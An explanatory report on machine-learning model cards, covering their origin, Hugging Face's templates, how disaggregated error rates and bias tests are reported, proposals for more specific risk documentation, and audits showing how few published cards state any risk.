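# What model cards say about risks and biases, and how templates shape it

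## What is a model card?

A model card is a document that developers publish with a machine-learning model to describe its purpose, training, testing, limits and risks. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues at Google and the University of Toronto, introduced the format. By 2022 model cards were standard practice at many large organisations, according to Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook*. Hugging Face runs the main public site for sharing models, where the card is the page visitors see when they open a model's entry.

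### Models, fine-tuning and benchmarks

A trained model is software that got its behaviour from examples. To build one that picks out smiling faces, developers collect photographs that people have labelled "smiling" or "not smiling", rather than writing rules about the corners of the mouth. A training procedure then adjusts a long list of numbers inside the program, called parameters, until the program's answers mostly match the labels. In late October 2026, the trending models on the first page of *Models*, Hugging Face's public listing, had from about 200 million to 763 billion parameters.

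Many people who publish a model made it by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. The smile detector that Mitchell and colleagues used as a worked example began as a face-recognition model and was trained further on labelled photographs to detect smiles. Fine-tuning costs less than training from scratch, so a great many models can derive from one popular model, and a fault in the original can pass to any of them. Constellation Research, an analyst firm, quotes a 2026 count by Hugging Face of 151,448 models on the site that derive from Qwen, a family of models by the Chinese company Alibaba. Roughly 200 more appeared every day in the first seven months of the year.

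Developers usually measure a model with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with known answers, scored the same way for every model so that people can compare the results. For example, a Hugging Face entry for the language model Yi-34B listed a score of 64.59 on the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of school science questions. The model answered about 65% of the questions correctly after seeing 25 solved examples. This score is useful for ranking Yi-34B against other models, but it is little help to someone who wants to know how the model handles questions in Portuguese or responds to a question about suicide.

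Someone who downloads a model can't tell from the file whether it works badly for a particular group, such as older men. The file contains only parameters, and no single parameter identifies such a fault. Trying a few inputs helps a little, but a fault that affects one group shows up only when someone tests the model on data from that group. The developer knows what went into the training data and may have run such tests, but the person who downloads the model knows neither unless the developer writes it down. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that biases in commercial systems came to light only after the systems were in use and the people they had harmed reported the problems.

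### Where the idea came from

The best-known case was face analysis. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) later tested three commercial systems that classify a person's gender from a photograph. Two existing benchmarks consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% and 86.2%), so Buolamwini and Gebru built a new test set balanced by gender and skin type. On this set, the highest error rate of any system was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

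A made-up example shows how a gap like that can go unnoticed. A test set has 1,000 photographs, 50 of them of darker-skinned women. If a system gets 17 of those 50 wrong and 8 of the other 950, it makes 25 mistakes in all. Its developer can truthfully report 97.5% accuracy, even though the system was wrong on 34% of the photographs of darker-skinned women.

Mitchell, Gebru and seven colleagues proposed model cards at a conference in January 2019. They said that whoever releases a model should publish a one- or two-page record of what the model is for, how the developers tested it and how well it did. Above all, they asked for disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting test results separately for different groups of people, for different conditions, and for combinations of groups such as older men or darker-skinned women.

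"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes an example card for a smile detector. When the model labelled a photograph of an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. It also missed many real smiles among men as a whole. The card says that nobody should use the model to detect emotions, because the people who labelled the photographs judged how a face looked, not what the person felt. It also says that the model could not be tested across races or skin types because the photographs had no labels for them.

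A second example covered a classifier that scores how "toxic" an online comment is. Its first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", as some users had already noticed, and the fifth version treated them more evenly. Mitchell and colleagues concluded from this that a card needs an update with every release. They also hoped that teams that had to write a card at launch might find such biases earlier, but they had no evidence yet that writing one changes what a team looks for.

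Similar proposals for datasets appeared around the same time. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) proposed documenting the collections of text and images that developers train models on, much as the electronics industry provides a sheet of operating characteristics and test results with every component. A draft was already in circulation when the model card paper appeared, and Mitchell and colleagues intended their cards to accompany datasheets, with the datasheet covering the training data and the card covering the resulting model.

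They also pointed to medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration had required drug companies since 1998 to break down trial results by age, race and gender. No regulator required model cards. The authors conceded that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and that no standard was likely to prevent misleading cards in the near term. They therefore recommended using cards alongside other tools, such as outside audits.

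### How cards work on Hugging Face

Hugging Face listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. More than 18 million people use the site, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, the chip maker that has agreed to buy Hugging Face. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the companies expect to complete the sale in the first half of 2027.

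Each model on the site has a repository, a folder that holds the model's files. The model card is the file named README.md. The developer writes it in Markdown, which is plain text with simple marks for headings and links, and the site displays it as a web page.

Hugging Face's guide *Model Cards* describes the file as having two parts. The metadata is at the top, between two lines of three dashes, and consists of labelled fields for details such as the model's language, licence, training datasets and benchmark scores. The site uses these fields to show the licence on the page and to let visitors filter the list of models. Developers do not have to type all of them, because many programs for building models add metadata automatically on upload. One field names the base model, so visitors to a fine-tuned model's page can find the original and read its card too.

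Below the metadata is free text of any length. Hugging Face advises developers to describe the model's intended uses and limitations here, including biases and ethical considerations. None of the metadata fields in the guide is for this information. The closest thing is an optional tag, "not-for-all-audiences", which puts a notice in front of the card that visitors have to click through. Visitors can therefore filter for French models under a particular licence, but to find models whose developers tested them for bias, they have to open the cards and read them.

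The card is also optional in practice. DataLab's *moderation_layer*, a text classifier that anyone can download, has the words "No model card" where the description would be. None of Hugging Face's guidance mentions a reviewer who checks a card before it goes public. Hugging Face's *Moderation* lets any user report a repository for an ethical or legal problem, or because it does not work, and the report opens a public discussion. *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* explains that if users flag a model as high risk, the company considers making it less visible, asking the owner to restrict access, or disabling it. These steps deal with dangerous models. If a card left out a known bias or claimed a test that nobody ran, a user would have to notice first.

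Model cards on Hugging Face differ from system cards, the longer safety reports that large AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish with a new model or product. Company staff write system cards about their own safety tests, and these reports can run past a hundred pages. A single student may write a Hugging Face card in an evening. Some companies also call their long reports model cards.

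### Bias, risk and limitation

People use these three words loosely and often together, but Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template*, a guide to filling out a card section by section, defines each one separately.

A bias is "a stereotype or disproportionate performance (skew) for some subpopulations". A dictation program has a bias if it mishears people with a Scottish accent twice as often as other speakers, and so does a story-writing model if it makes every nurse a woman.

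A risk is "a socially-relevant issue that the model might cause". For example, if a chatbot gives confident medical advice, someone with chest pain may stay at home when they should have called an ambulance. The developer can list a risk even if the harm hasn't happened yet.

A limitation is a likely way for the model to fail that users can do something about by following the card's recommendations. Suppose a translation model drops the end of any text longer than two pages. The developer can state this and advise users to split long texts. (The definition is narrower than ordinary usage, since plenty of failures have no known remedy, and a developer would presumably want to list those too.)

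Hugging Face treats biases and risks as both social and technical, and limitations as mostly technical, but acknowledges that they sometimes cannot be separated. For example, the dictation program's trouble with Scottish accents is a bias. It becomes a risk if an emergency call centre relies on the transcripts, and a developer who had never collected Scottish recordings might well list it as a limitation.

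Hugging Face's guide assigns limitations to one role, and biases and risks to another. The developer who trained the model can help most with limitations. For biases and risks, Hugging Face wants someone skilled in how technology and society interact, such as a lawyer, ethicist, sociologist or rights advocate. One person may fill several roles, and presumably fills them all for a hobbyist's upload.

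### Who reads cards, and what they need

Mitchell and colleagues listed seven kinds of reader, from machine-learning specialists to people affected by a model they did not choose. The toxicity classifier in their paper can show how much these readers' needs differ.

A small company that wants to use the model to filter comments on its web forum is a reuser, and it needs to know whether the model suits the job. Much of the answer is in one line of the card, which says that the developers do not intend the model for fully automated moderation, so a human should review what it flags. The company would also want to know which sorts of comment the model gets wrong and whether the licence allows commercial use.

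A regulator looking into the forum needs error rates for different groups more than evidence that the product works well overall. It needs to know how the developers measured those rates, and enough about the model's intended use to judge whether the company stayed within it. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that cards would also help policymakers work out what to ask about a model.

A forum user whose comment disappeared because it contained the word "gay" needs to learn, in plain language, that this is a known fault and where to complain. Mitchell and colleagues thought that people in this position might use a card to seek a remedy, and their outline includes a contact address. But the user would first have to find out which model the forum runs, and the card doesn't help with that.

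Hugging Face acknowledges in its guidebook that writing one document for all these readers is hard. A table of error rates suits the regulator but may mean nothing to the forum user. A sentence such as "this model may be biased" is easy to read but doesn't give any of these readers something to act on.

### What cards contain, and whether templates are the cause

A researcher can learn what developers disclose by reading a sample of published model cards, counting how many have a risk section, and checking whether each section states an actual risk. A risk section is any part of a card about biases, risks, limitations or misuse, whatever its heading. The method is simple, but laborious when there are millions of models.

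It is harder to establish whether templates lead developers to include that content. A template is a ready-made outline for a card, with headings, questions and sometimes default text. Hugging Face released an updated one in 2022, and a button on the site now copies it into a developer's README.md. If cards built on the template discuss bias more often than cards written from scratch, the heading may have reminded developers of something they would otherwise have left out. But developers who already cared about bias may have been more likely to look for a template, or their employers may have required both a template and a discussion of bias. The template also contains the word "bias", so a search for that word will find it in cards whose developers wrote nothing about it. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher has to vary the template among similar developers, for instance by giving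 some a question about risks and others a blank page.

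## What do the templates ask developers to report?

The outline that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 has nine sections, each with a few questions for the developer. They cover basic facts about the model, its intended use, the factors that may affect how well it works, the metrics, the test data, the training data, the quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and any remaining caveats and advice. Only the ethics section is explicitly about risk, but a reader would learn most about a model's biases from the sections on factors, metrics and quantitative analyses, where the developer chooses which groups to test and how to measure error, then reports the results for each group.

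Some other sections also address risk, though to a lesser extent. In the intended use section, developers list uses that are out of scope, an idea that Mitchell and colleagues took from warning labels on food and toys. For evaluation data, Mitchell and colleagues want hard cases as well as typical ones. They ask a developer whose model is for one workplace to also test it on people from outside, such as children and the elderly. They ask a company that keeps its training data secret to still publish how the data are distributed across groups.

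### Relevant factors and tested factors

In this outline, a factor is anything that may change how well the model works. It can be a group of people, an instrument such as a camera, or a condition such as dim light or humid air. Developers first list the factors likely to matter and explain how they chose them. Then they list the factors they tested and, if the two lists differ, explain why.

Asking developers to explain the difference is valuable because it gets them to disclose tests they did not run. The example card for the smile detector lists gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as relevant factors. The team tested only gender and age, and explained that no public collection of smiling faces had labels for the rest. Someone who wants to run the detector on a doorbell camera at night therefore knows that the team never tested it under those conditions.

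The card also states that outside annotators labeled each person's gender and age by appearance, with two options for each. Mitchell and colleagues recommend using labels that people chose for themselves, or else stating clearly that the labels record how someone looked to others.

### Errors for each group

A smile detector can label an unsmiling face as smiling (a false positive) or miss a real smile (a false negative). A confusion matrix is a table that counts these mistakes alongside the correct answers. The made-up example below covers 200 photographs of younger women, half of whom are smiling, and 200 of older men, a fifth of whom are smiling.

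| | Younger women | Older men |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling, labelled "smiling" | 90 | 36 |
| Smiling, labelled "not smiling" | 10 | 4 |
| Not smiling, labelled "smiling" | 10 | 16 |
| Not smiling, labelled "not smiling" | 90 | 144 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate (share of unsmiling faces labelled "smiling") | 10% | 10% |
| False negative rate (share of smiling faces labelled "not smiling") | 10% | 10% |
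| False discovery rate (share of "smiling" labels that are wrong) | 10% | 31% |
| False omission rate (share of "not smiling" labels that are wrong) | 10% | 3% |

A developer who published only the accuracy, false positive rate and false negative rate would report no difference between the groups. Yet a "smiling" label is wrong 31% of the time for older men (16 of 52) and 10% of the time for younger women (10 of 100). Few of the older men are smiling, so false positives make up a larger share of their "smiling" labels. An app that used these labels to collect smiling photos would put many photos in an older man's album in which he isn't smiling.

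Equal false positive and false negative rates satisfy one formal definition of fairness, equality of odds. The made-up detector meets that definition and still has a threefold gap in its false discovery rate. Mitchell and colleagues recommend listing all four error rates and saying which ones the developer prioritised, because people care about different errors. For instance, the operator of a surveillance system may worry most about missed faces, while the people under surveillance may worry most about false matches.

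The real smile detector's high false discovery rate for older men could come from the same arithmetic, from the detector performing worse on older men's faces, or from both. The other three rates help a reader tell which.

According to *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness when the test data accurately represent an unequal population. If the data are a skewed sample, results by group may not be valid unless the developer makes explicit assumptions about how the skew arose. Neither the 2019 outline nor Hugging Face's template has a question about such assumptions.

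All these rates also depend on the decision threshold. A detector like this one typically gives each face a score between 0 and 1, and the developer decides how high a score must be to count as a smile. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and more missed smiles. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to report which threshold they used and why, and suggest that an online card include a slider so readers can try others. For the smile detector, Mitchell and colleagues chose 0.5, at which all four overall error rates were between 4% and 14%.

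The outline asks for results for single groups and for combinations of groups. To show why combinations matter, Mitchell and colleagues describe a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women were white secretaries and the Black employees were men in factory jobs, so counting women and Black employees separately could not reveal discrimination against Black women.

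Combinations also leave fewer examples in each group. If a model gets 2 of 20 photographs wrong, its error rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. Mitchell and colleagues ask for such intervals where possible. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) partly addresses the problem by fitting a statistical model across the groups instead of treating each one separately. Its estimates are more accurate than the standard method's, even for groups with fewer than 25 observations.

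A developer therefore makes many choices before reporting any number on the card. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Krones and colleagues, 2021) argues that developers should document these choices and their reasons, since some of the choices change the results.

### The five ethical questions

Under "ethical considerations", Mitchell and colleagues suggest five topics:

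- **Data:** Does the model use sensitive data, for example about race or religion?
- **Human life:** Is the model meant for decisions about matters such as health or safety, or could someone use it for them?
- **Mitigations:** What did the developers do to reduce risks?
- **Risks and harms:** What could go wrong, whom would it hurt, how likely is it and how bad would it be?
- **Use cases:** Are any known uses especially fraught?

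"Model Cards for Model Reporting" lists questions about risks and harms that developers "may want to explore". It says that a developer who can't work out the likelihood or size of a harm should write that they considered it and that it remains unknown.

The ethics section of Mitchell and colleagues' own smile-detector card is a single bullet point. They write that the faces belong to celebrities and that "No new information is inferred or annotated." This partly answers the question about data, but they don't say whether faces with gender and age labels count as sensitive. The bullet doesn't address human life, mitigations, or risks and harms. They partly answer the question about fraught uses under intended use, where they warn against using the model to detect emotions. They don't describe what could happen if someone ignored the warning, such as an employer marking down job applicants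 who seemed unfriendly on video.

The trouble with older men's photographs is also hard to find in the card. The card shows the error rates in charts, but the explanation is in the main text of the paper, along with the advice that the model may not suit a diverse audience and that further training on pictures of older men might help. Either point would have fitted under "caveats and recommendations", where developers are supposed to put remaining concerns and advice for users. The card's caveats are about the test data, which has no labels for race or skin type, only two genders, and no details of camera or lighting.

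The toxicity classifier's card has a similar gap. Its ethics section lists the team's five guiding values (community, transparency, inclusivity, privacy and topic-neutrality) and explains that the model ignores a user's history for privacy reasons. It does not say whom a wrong score could hurt, even though the charts show that the first version did badly on comments containing the word "gay".

In both cards, the answers to the testing questions include specific and sometimes unflattering facts. The answers to the ethics questions contain very little, even though the people answering had written those questions themselves. One likely reason is that developers can look up which groups they tested but have to think hard about who might get hurt. Both cards were short prototypes for a conference paper, so they are weak evidence of what a product team would write.

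Some later software kept the five topics. For example, the model card template in mlr3fairness, an add-on for the programming language R, gives each topic its own heading and refers developers to the 2019 paper for guidance.

### Hugging Face's template

In the "Bias, Risks, and Limitations" section of its annotated template, Hugging Face replaced the five topics with one question: "What are the known or foreseeable issues stemming from this model?" A "Recommendations" field follows for advice on dealing with those issues, from shrinking an image to filtering explicit content. Foreseeable misuse goes in a separate field under "Uses".

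Developers could answer the open question with everything that Mitchell and colleagues asked about, but it does not prompt them for most of it. A developer could name a harm, the people it would affect and how likely it is, or write only "this model may be biased". The template field has no question about what developers did during training to reduce risks.

The evaluation part is closer to the 2019 outline. It has fields for the test data, factors, metrics, results and a plain summary. Hugging Face advises developers to break results down by task, subject area and population group, but acknowledges that they mostly use this part for overall benchmark scores.

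Hugging Face asks which characteristics will influence the model's behaviour, but drops the useful question of why developers left any of them untested. A team that documented the smile detector on this template could still mention the missing tests for skin type and lighting, but the template wouldn't prompt it to. The template also has no field for the decision threshold.

An optional part called "Societal Impact Assessment" is more specific. Hugging Face suggests three questions: whether the model is safe for children and why, whether anyone tested it for risks of sexual imagery made without consent (including child sexual exploitation material), and whether anyone tested it for risks involving violence and what they found.

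An earlier wording asked whether a model could do such things. SemanticDiff's *Update model-card-annotated.md (#1418)*, a record of the edit, explains that most image generators that can produce partial nudity can produce something that might count as intimate imagery, but the danger depends on how easy that is and how realistic the pictures look. The new wording avoids a yes-or-no verdict on the model, but a developer can now answer the question about intimate imagery with "yes, we tested it" and leave out the results, because only the question about violence asks for them.

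Hugging Face's template divides the work among three roles. The project organizer describes the model and its uses and is the contact for updates to the card. The developer's tasks include supplying the test results, and the "sociotechnic", a specialist in technology and society, helps with the part on misuse. Ideally, all three decide together which data, factors and metrics to use. The template doesn't assign the societal impact questions to any of them.

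The template's structure is based partly on existing cards. According to Hugging Face's *User Studies*, the team listed the sections that recurred in the cards of roughly the 100 most downloaded models that had one, and combined them with the structure of the card for Bloom, a large language model. It then surveyed eight people, including two engineers, a lawyer and a research intern. They ranked the section on bias, risks and limitations second in reading order, but found it the hardest to write. Eight people, most of them in different jobs, can't show how developers in general feel, but the difficulty is plausible given how much the one question leaves to the writer.

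Hugging Face gives less help elsewhere. *Building a model card*, a page from its online course, lists seven sections and explains what to write in each except "Limitations and bias". The nearest guidance is under "Intended uses & limitations", where developers can note where the model is likely to perform poorly. The course does ask for the decision threshold, which the longer template omits. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* covers limitations, biases and ethical considerations in a single sentence.

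The table compares the 2019 outline with Hugging Face's annotated template.

| | Mitchell and colleagues | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about risk | Sensitive data, decisions about human life, mitigations, risks and harms, fraught uses | Known or foreseeable issues, recommendations, foreseeable misuse |
| Questions about groups | Which factors matter, which ones the developer tested and why the lists differ; results for single and combined groups | Which characteristics will influence the model; results ideally broken down by them |
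| How specific | Asks who could suffer harm, how likely it is and how severe | Open, except for the optional questions on children, intimate imagery and violence |
| Optional? | All voluntary; authors may adapt the sections | No "optional" label on the main risk question; societal impact is optional, and so is the card itself |
| Who should answer | Nobody in particular, though legal and privacy experts should help choose the groups | Sociotechnic for bias and risk, developer for limitations and results |
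| What would count as an answer | A harm with its likely victims, probability and severity, or a note that these remain unknown | Any issue, from a measured error rate to "may be biased" |

### Proposals for more specific questions

Developers can only answer an open question with risks they already have in mind. For example, Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, cites interviews in which almost two thirds of machine-learning practitioners rated security as important or very important. Yet 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks the interviewers mentioned, such as poisoning, where an attacker tampers with the training data. Those practitioners could answer Hugging Face's question honestly without mentioning an attack. Appel proposes adding a security section to model cards and datasheets.

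*"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (Kennedy-Mayo and Gord, 2024) keeps the five ethical topics under a new heading, "risk environment and risk management". It also adds a section on trustworthiness, based on guidelines from a European Commission expert group, the OECD and the US standards agency NIST. Some questions in this section appear in neither of the other two templates, such as how a person can contest a decision made by the model, for example the wrongful removal of their forum comment, and who is liable if the model causes harm. Kennedy-Mayo and Gord left real completed examples to future work, so it is unclear how a company would publicly answer the question about liability.

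In *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*, Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023) propose a shared public library of Risk Cards, one for each risk. They consider model cards too narrow because many models have the same risks, and general lists of harms too broad for judging a particular product. They also define risk more strictly than Hugging Face does, as how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. For example, bleach is a hazard, a chemical burn is a harm, and the risk is the likelihood and severity of the burn. A language model that makes up facts may therefore be a high risk when people ask it about politics and a low risk when they use it to write fiction.

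Each Risk Card describes one risk, cites evidence or gives a realistic scenario, and includes an example of harmful output. It also pairs the people at risk with the type of harm. On the card for hate speech, readers may suffer psychological harm, the group under attack social harm, and the publisher legal harm. The card also states the conditions for harm. For example, the publisher is at risk only if it releases the text without a statement disavowing it.

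To use the library, assessors pick the cards that fit a product and try to produce each harm by hand. They record which inputs worked, which failed and how many they tried. Derczynski and colleagues prefer assessors from outside the company, because a company that judges its own model has a conflict of interest. A developer could then attach the relevant cards to a model card. This would help developers who don't know what to write, since recognising a risk on a list is easier than thinking of one. But the library needs volunteers to keep it current, and testing by hand takes far more work than writing a paragraph. *LITMUS* (2026) describes software that does part of this work by listing relevant risks for a given use from a fixed set and retrieving published evidence for or against each.

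Fairness Cards cover how developers test for bias. Developers can calculate the error rates in the 2019 outline only when there is a right answer, such as whether a face is smiling. But a model's story about a nurse has no correct version, so the developer has to choose what to ask the model for and what to count as a stereotype.

Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, show how much the first choice can matter. They had one language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write 3,200 short texts about Christian and Muslim men and women who worked as chief executives, nurses, engineers or teachers. They asked for four kinds of text and counted how many contained at least one word from a list of twelve, such as "submissive" or "aggressive". These were the rates for whichever of the four groups fared worst:

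| Kind of text | Highest rate for any group |
|---|---|
| Description of a job applicant | 6.5% |
| Story | 23% |
| Account of a workplace incident | 13% |
| Personnel memo | 4% |

With a threshold of 5%, an auditor would flag the stories for all four groups and the memos for none. The 23% is a poor measure of prejudice, because the word list includes "quiet" and "emotional", which can appear innocently in a story, and the stories were about 30% longer than the other texts. But the experiment shows that a statement such as "we tested for stereotypes and found few" means little unless the developer explains what they asked the model to write.

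The amount of randomness in the output also affected the results. Vladimirova and colleagues told a model from the French company Mistral that one of two people, Philippe and Elena, was a manager and the other an assistant, and gave a hobby or dislike for each as a clue. With one set of clues and little randomness, the model chose Elena as the manager in 50% of answers and Philippe in 26%. With the same clues and more randomness, it chose Philippe in 28% and Elena in 26%. Each figure comes from only 50 answers, so the near tie may be chance, but Elena's large lead disappeared.

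A Fairness Card has eight mandatory fields. Several resemble parts of the 2019 outline, such as intended use, groups and mitigations. The main addition is the test procedure, which includes the exact inputs, randomness settings, number of samples and treatment of refusals. Refusals matter because a chatbot can look unbiased if it declines to answer questions about one religion and the tester discards the refusals. Developers must also state what result would count as a failure and how they will monitor the model after release.

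Vladimirova and colleagues concede that a company could choose flattering inputs and still fill in every field. They also discuss the objection that a standard card encourages box-ticking. They answer that the card standardises disclosure but leaves the definition of fairness open, so that others can see the choices and dispute them. This works best when outsiders can run the model themselves. If a company changes its chatbot without notice, outsiders cannot repeat the test on the version the card describes.

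All these proposals make cards longer, and researchers disagree about how long a card should be. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found 947 different section names in the cards it covered, including 97 for usage information alone. It proposes a common core of 20 to 30 fields. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) drew up 217 items from existing templates and cards. A student with little time is more likely to finish the shorter form. But its fields include "known risk domains", which is close to the open question that Hugging Face's respondents found hardest to answer.

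## How many published cards say anything about risks or biases?

Published estimates range from about 2% to 75% of cards. They come from audits, in which researchers check a set of published cards against a fixed list of questions or search terms. The audits differ mainly in which models they cover and whether they count a heading with nothing under it. The best estimate for Hugging Face as a whole is that about 2% of cards stated any risk, bias or limitation in mid-2024. Cards for the most downloaded models do so more often, though it is hard to say by how much.

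### Models without a card

About a third of the models on Hugging Face have no card. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) found a README.md file for 2,012,244 (66.4%) of the 3,030,698 public models created up to 2 September 2026. They were studying how often people on the site mention the European Union's AI law, so they checked only whether the file existed, not whether it contained anything useful. The true share with a card may be slightly higher, because some repositories disappeared or became private before the team could fetch their cards.

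The share of models with a card has risen since 2022. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) counted 55,280 models in July 2022, of which 21,902 (40%) had a card that wasn't empty. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found cards for 32,111 of 74,970 models in October 2022. They report this as 44.2%, but their counts give 42.8%. By 2025 the share had reached 67%, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025).

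Many of these cards are short. Half of the 1,247,149 cards in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* had 238 words or fewer, and the shortest had 11 characters. (The longest ran to about 2.8 million words.)

Missing cards affect fewer users than these shares suggest, because models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads in Liang and colleagues' data.

### Cards that people read by hand

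In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (2023), Bhat, Coursey and colleagues rated 132 documents by hand. Fifty were Hugging Face cards for models with more than 5,000 downloads a month. Another 24 were model cards on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and 28 came from companies. The remaining 30, included for comparison, were GitHub descriptions that didn't claim to be model cards.

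The team turned the 2019 outline into 22 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the document explains when to use the model. Three were about ethics: whether the document discusses ethical considerations, whether it describes how the developers dealt with ethical issues, and whether it gives concrete measurements.

Bhat and colleagues first tried to judge how well a document covered each topic, but the raters disagreed too often, so they used yes-or-no questions instead. Even these took several rounds of revision. In the second round, agreement was 0.59 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After the team clarified the three most disputed questions, agreement on those rose to 0.73, and one author then rated the whole set. A "yes" means only that the document mentions the topic, whether or not the information is complete or correct.

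35% of the documents discussed bias or ethics, and 32% said when not to use the model. Fewer than 10% described how the developers had dealt with an ethical issue, and fewer than 10% gave measurements.

The 35% comes almost entirely from companies and from developers on GitHub who had chosen to write a model card. Of the 50 Hugging Face cards, one discussed ethics or bias. With a sample that small, the true rate among such popular models could have been as high as about 11%. The raters also deliberately didn't follow links, because Mitchell and colleagues had wanted the card itself to contain the important information. As many as 44% of the Hugging Face cards simply said that the model implemented a particular academic paper, and a discussion of bias in that paper didn't count.

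*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* covered 378 Hugging Face cards from July 2022 and similarly found that developers addressed ethical considerations less often than any other topic.

A newer paper, *AI Transparency Atlas* (December 2025), reports far higher rates. It rated each topic in 100 Hugging Face cards as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. About 65% of the cards covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias and fairness, though often superficially. The paper describes several safety topics as below 50%, but the only rate it gives that is that low is about 20%, for interpretability (how well people can understand how the model works).

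These 100 cards can't be typical of the site. More than 90% of them reported evaluation metrics, whereas audits of tens or hundreds of thousands of models found evaluation results in about 16%. The sample probably contained many well-known models from large developers, so the 60% best describes models of that kind.

### Keyword searches

The larger audits rely on software. Liang and colleagues searched all 32,111 cards that were on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022 for words that signal each section, so a mention of CO2, for example, counted as a section on environmental impact. Their filled-out rate for a section is the share of cards counted as having it.

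| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers were about four times as likely to describe how they trained a model as to mention its limitations. Among the 1,000 most downloaded models, 22% had a limitations section. These sections averaged 151 words, longer than most other sections.

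The 39% for popular models seems to conflict with the single card that Bhat and colleagues found among 50 popular models at about the same time. The results differ partly because the two studies measured different things. For example, a card's limitations section might say only that the model can read 1,024 tokens (pieces of words) at a time, without discussing ethics or bias.

A keyword search can overcount because it doesn't distinguish what developers wrote from what software added. Of the 639 environmental impact sections, 542 matched text that model-building software had inserted automatically. The search can also miss relevant statements, since a developer might write that a model "gets confused by photos taken at night" without using the word "limitation" or any other search term.

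Other keyword-style counts from this period gave similar rates. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an audit of 159,000 Hugging Face models that found information about bias for 18% of them and disclosure of training datasets for 14%. In *Model Card Analysis on the Hugging Face Hub*, Schölzel (2024) looked only at models with at least three likes and counted a card if one of its headings contained "risk", "bias", "limitation", "safety" or "ethic". The share of cards that counted rose from 10% to between 15% and 20% over the three years to September 2023.

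### What is under the headings

A heading is weak evidence that a developer wrote anything, because the section below it may still contain the template's placeholder text, such as "More Information Needed". Two audits from mid-2024 tried to filter out these placeholders.

For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) downloaded all 461,181 cards on the site in July 2024, when it had 765,973 models. They searched for sections on risks, limitations, bias, ethical considerations, out-of-scope uses, misuse, responsibility and safety, and found at least one in 64,116 cards (14%).

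Most of these sections had no substantive content. In 52,983 of them, the template's request for information about risks was still there. About 1,465 others lacked substance for other reasons, such as referring the reader to a different model's card. The remaining 9,668 cards had a substantive risk section, meaning one with at least one risk, bias or limitation. They make up 2.1% of all the cards and 1.3% of all the models.

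Many developers had also copied their text. When Rao and colleagues kept only the most downloaded card for each identical section, 2,672 cards remained, or 0.6% of the total. Among the 9,668 cards with content, about 72% were copies. Rao and colleagues describe 96% of risk sections as exact duplicates, but that figure includes the placeholders.

A copied warning can be useful, since a fine-tuned model can inherit the original's faults. But users can't learn from it whether fine-tuning made those faults better or worse.

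Of every 1,000 models on the site in July 2024, about 602 had a card, 84 had a card with a risk heading, and only 13 had a risk written under that heading. Those 13 cards shared three or four different texts.

Rao and colleagues used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to identify the individual risks. It agreed with human annotators on 90% of a sample of 50 cards, so the counts of risks are approximate. The count of unedited template text should be more reliable, since identical text is easy to recognise.

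A second team, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025), reached almost the same number with a different method in *Responsible AI in the OSS*. They started with the 700,072 models on the site on 15 June 2024 and excluded those whose files weren't public or that weren't readily usable, which left 456,545. They then ran a Hugging Face tool that checks whether sections of a card are complete. To screen out placeholder text, they first surveyed what popular model-building programs generate, then used pattern matching to find it.

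Chakraborti and colleagues found information about risks or limitations for 2.2% of the models they examined, evaluation results for 15.9% and carbon emissions for 0.7%. About one model in a thousand had all three. The rate for risks is much lower than the one Liang and colleagues had reported, and Chakraborti and colleagues attribute the difference to their removal of placeholders.

The two percentages have different denominators: Rao and colleagues divided by cards, while Chakraborti and colleagues divided by usable models, including those without a card. The raw counts are easier to compare. Using different software and working within weeks of each other, one team found about 10,000 substantive risk sections (2.2% of 456,545) and the other found 9,668. Both could have missed faults that developers described under unrelated headings, but because the counts are so close, a large error in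 either looks unlikely.

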